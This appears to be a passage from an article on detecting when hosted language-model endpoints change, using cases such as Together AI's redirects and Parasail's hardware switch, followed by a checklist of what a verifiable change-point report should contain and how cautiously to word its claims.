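Redirects can also follow one another. Together AI redirected DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on December 17, 2025, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, 2026. It now sends both older names to V3.1. If both names switched to V3.1 on January 23, a log of DeepSeek-V3 responses would contain two change points 37 days apart.

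The border inputs also revealed changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that these providers may have made the same swap as Together AI, but Together AI's changelog can't confirm what other providers did. Comparing the later replies with replies from V3.1 would test the idea directly.

In the other confirmed case, Parasail's staff attributed the December 2025 alarm to a switch of hardware suppliers. Stability Monitor had correctly detected a change in the replies, but a report that Parasail had updated its model would have been wrong. A hardware switch and a redirected model can both appear in a log as one abrupt change, and in these two cases, telling which had happened required information from the provider.

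### What a report should contain

Other people can check a claim about an old version of a model only if the analyst kept its replies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar point about political research. It recommends continuous monitoring that builds a record, because scholars will otherwise be unable to study the effects of past replies.

A report that others can check should include:

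- **The endpoint.** Give the exact model name, provider, gateway, account type, region and settings. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that one name can lead to different configurations for different users.
- **The log.** Publish the prompts, replies, times with time zone, errors and gaps. If the log is private, publish a cryptographic hash of it when collection ends. This short code changes if anyone edits the file, so an auditor who later sees the log can confirm that it is the original.
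- **The representation.** Name the features or the embedding model, with its version, and state whether the analyst chose them before looking at the results.
- **The analysis.** Give the code, exponent, minimum segment length, number and type of shuffles, significance level and random seed. List every endpoint and probe tested, including those that showed no change.
- **The results.** For each change point, give the date range, the p-value and the size of the change. Add the false alarm rate on a stable stretch and the smallest change the analysis could reliably detect.
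- **The checks.** Report the outcome of each one, including any that count against an update.
- **The provider's response.** Quote the question and the answer, or state when the analyst asked and that no answer came.

The wording of a claim should match the evidence. *KBF* flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and described them as "statistically inconsistent" with their references, without accusing the resellers of substituting models. The paper treats false alarms as its main safety concern because a false accusation would harm an honest provider. An analyst can write "the replies changed" based on the log alone. If the changelog has an entry for the same model, the analyst can add that the change coincided with an announced update. The analyst needs confirmation from the provider, or verified evidence of which weights it ran, to write "the provider changed the weights".

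For an imaginary endpoint with no such confirmation, suitable wording would be: "Replies from this endpoint to 20 fixed probes changed between June 9 and June 11, 2026 (p = 0.002), and had not changed back by June 30. The same probes showed no change at two other providers of the model. The cause is unknown."
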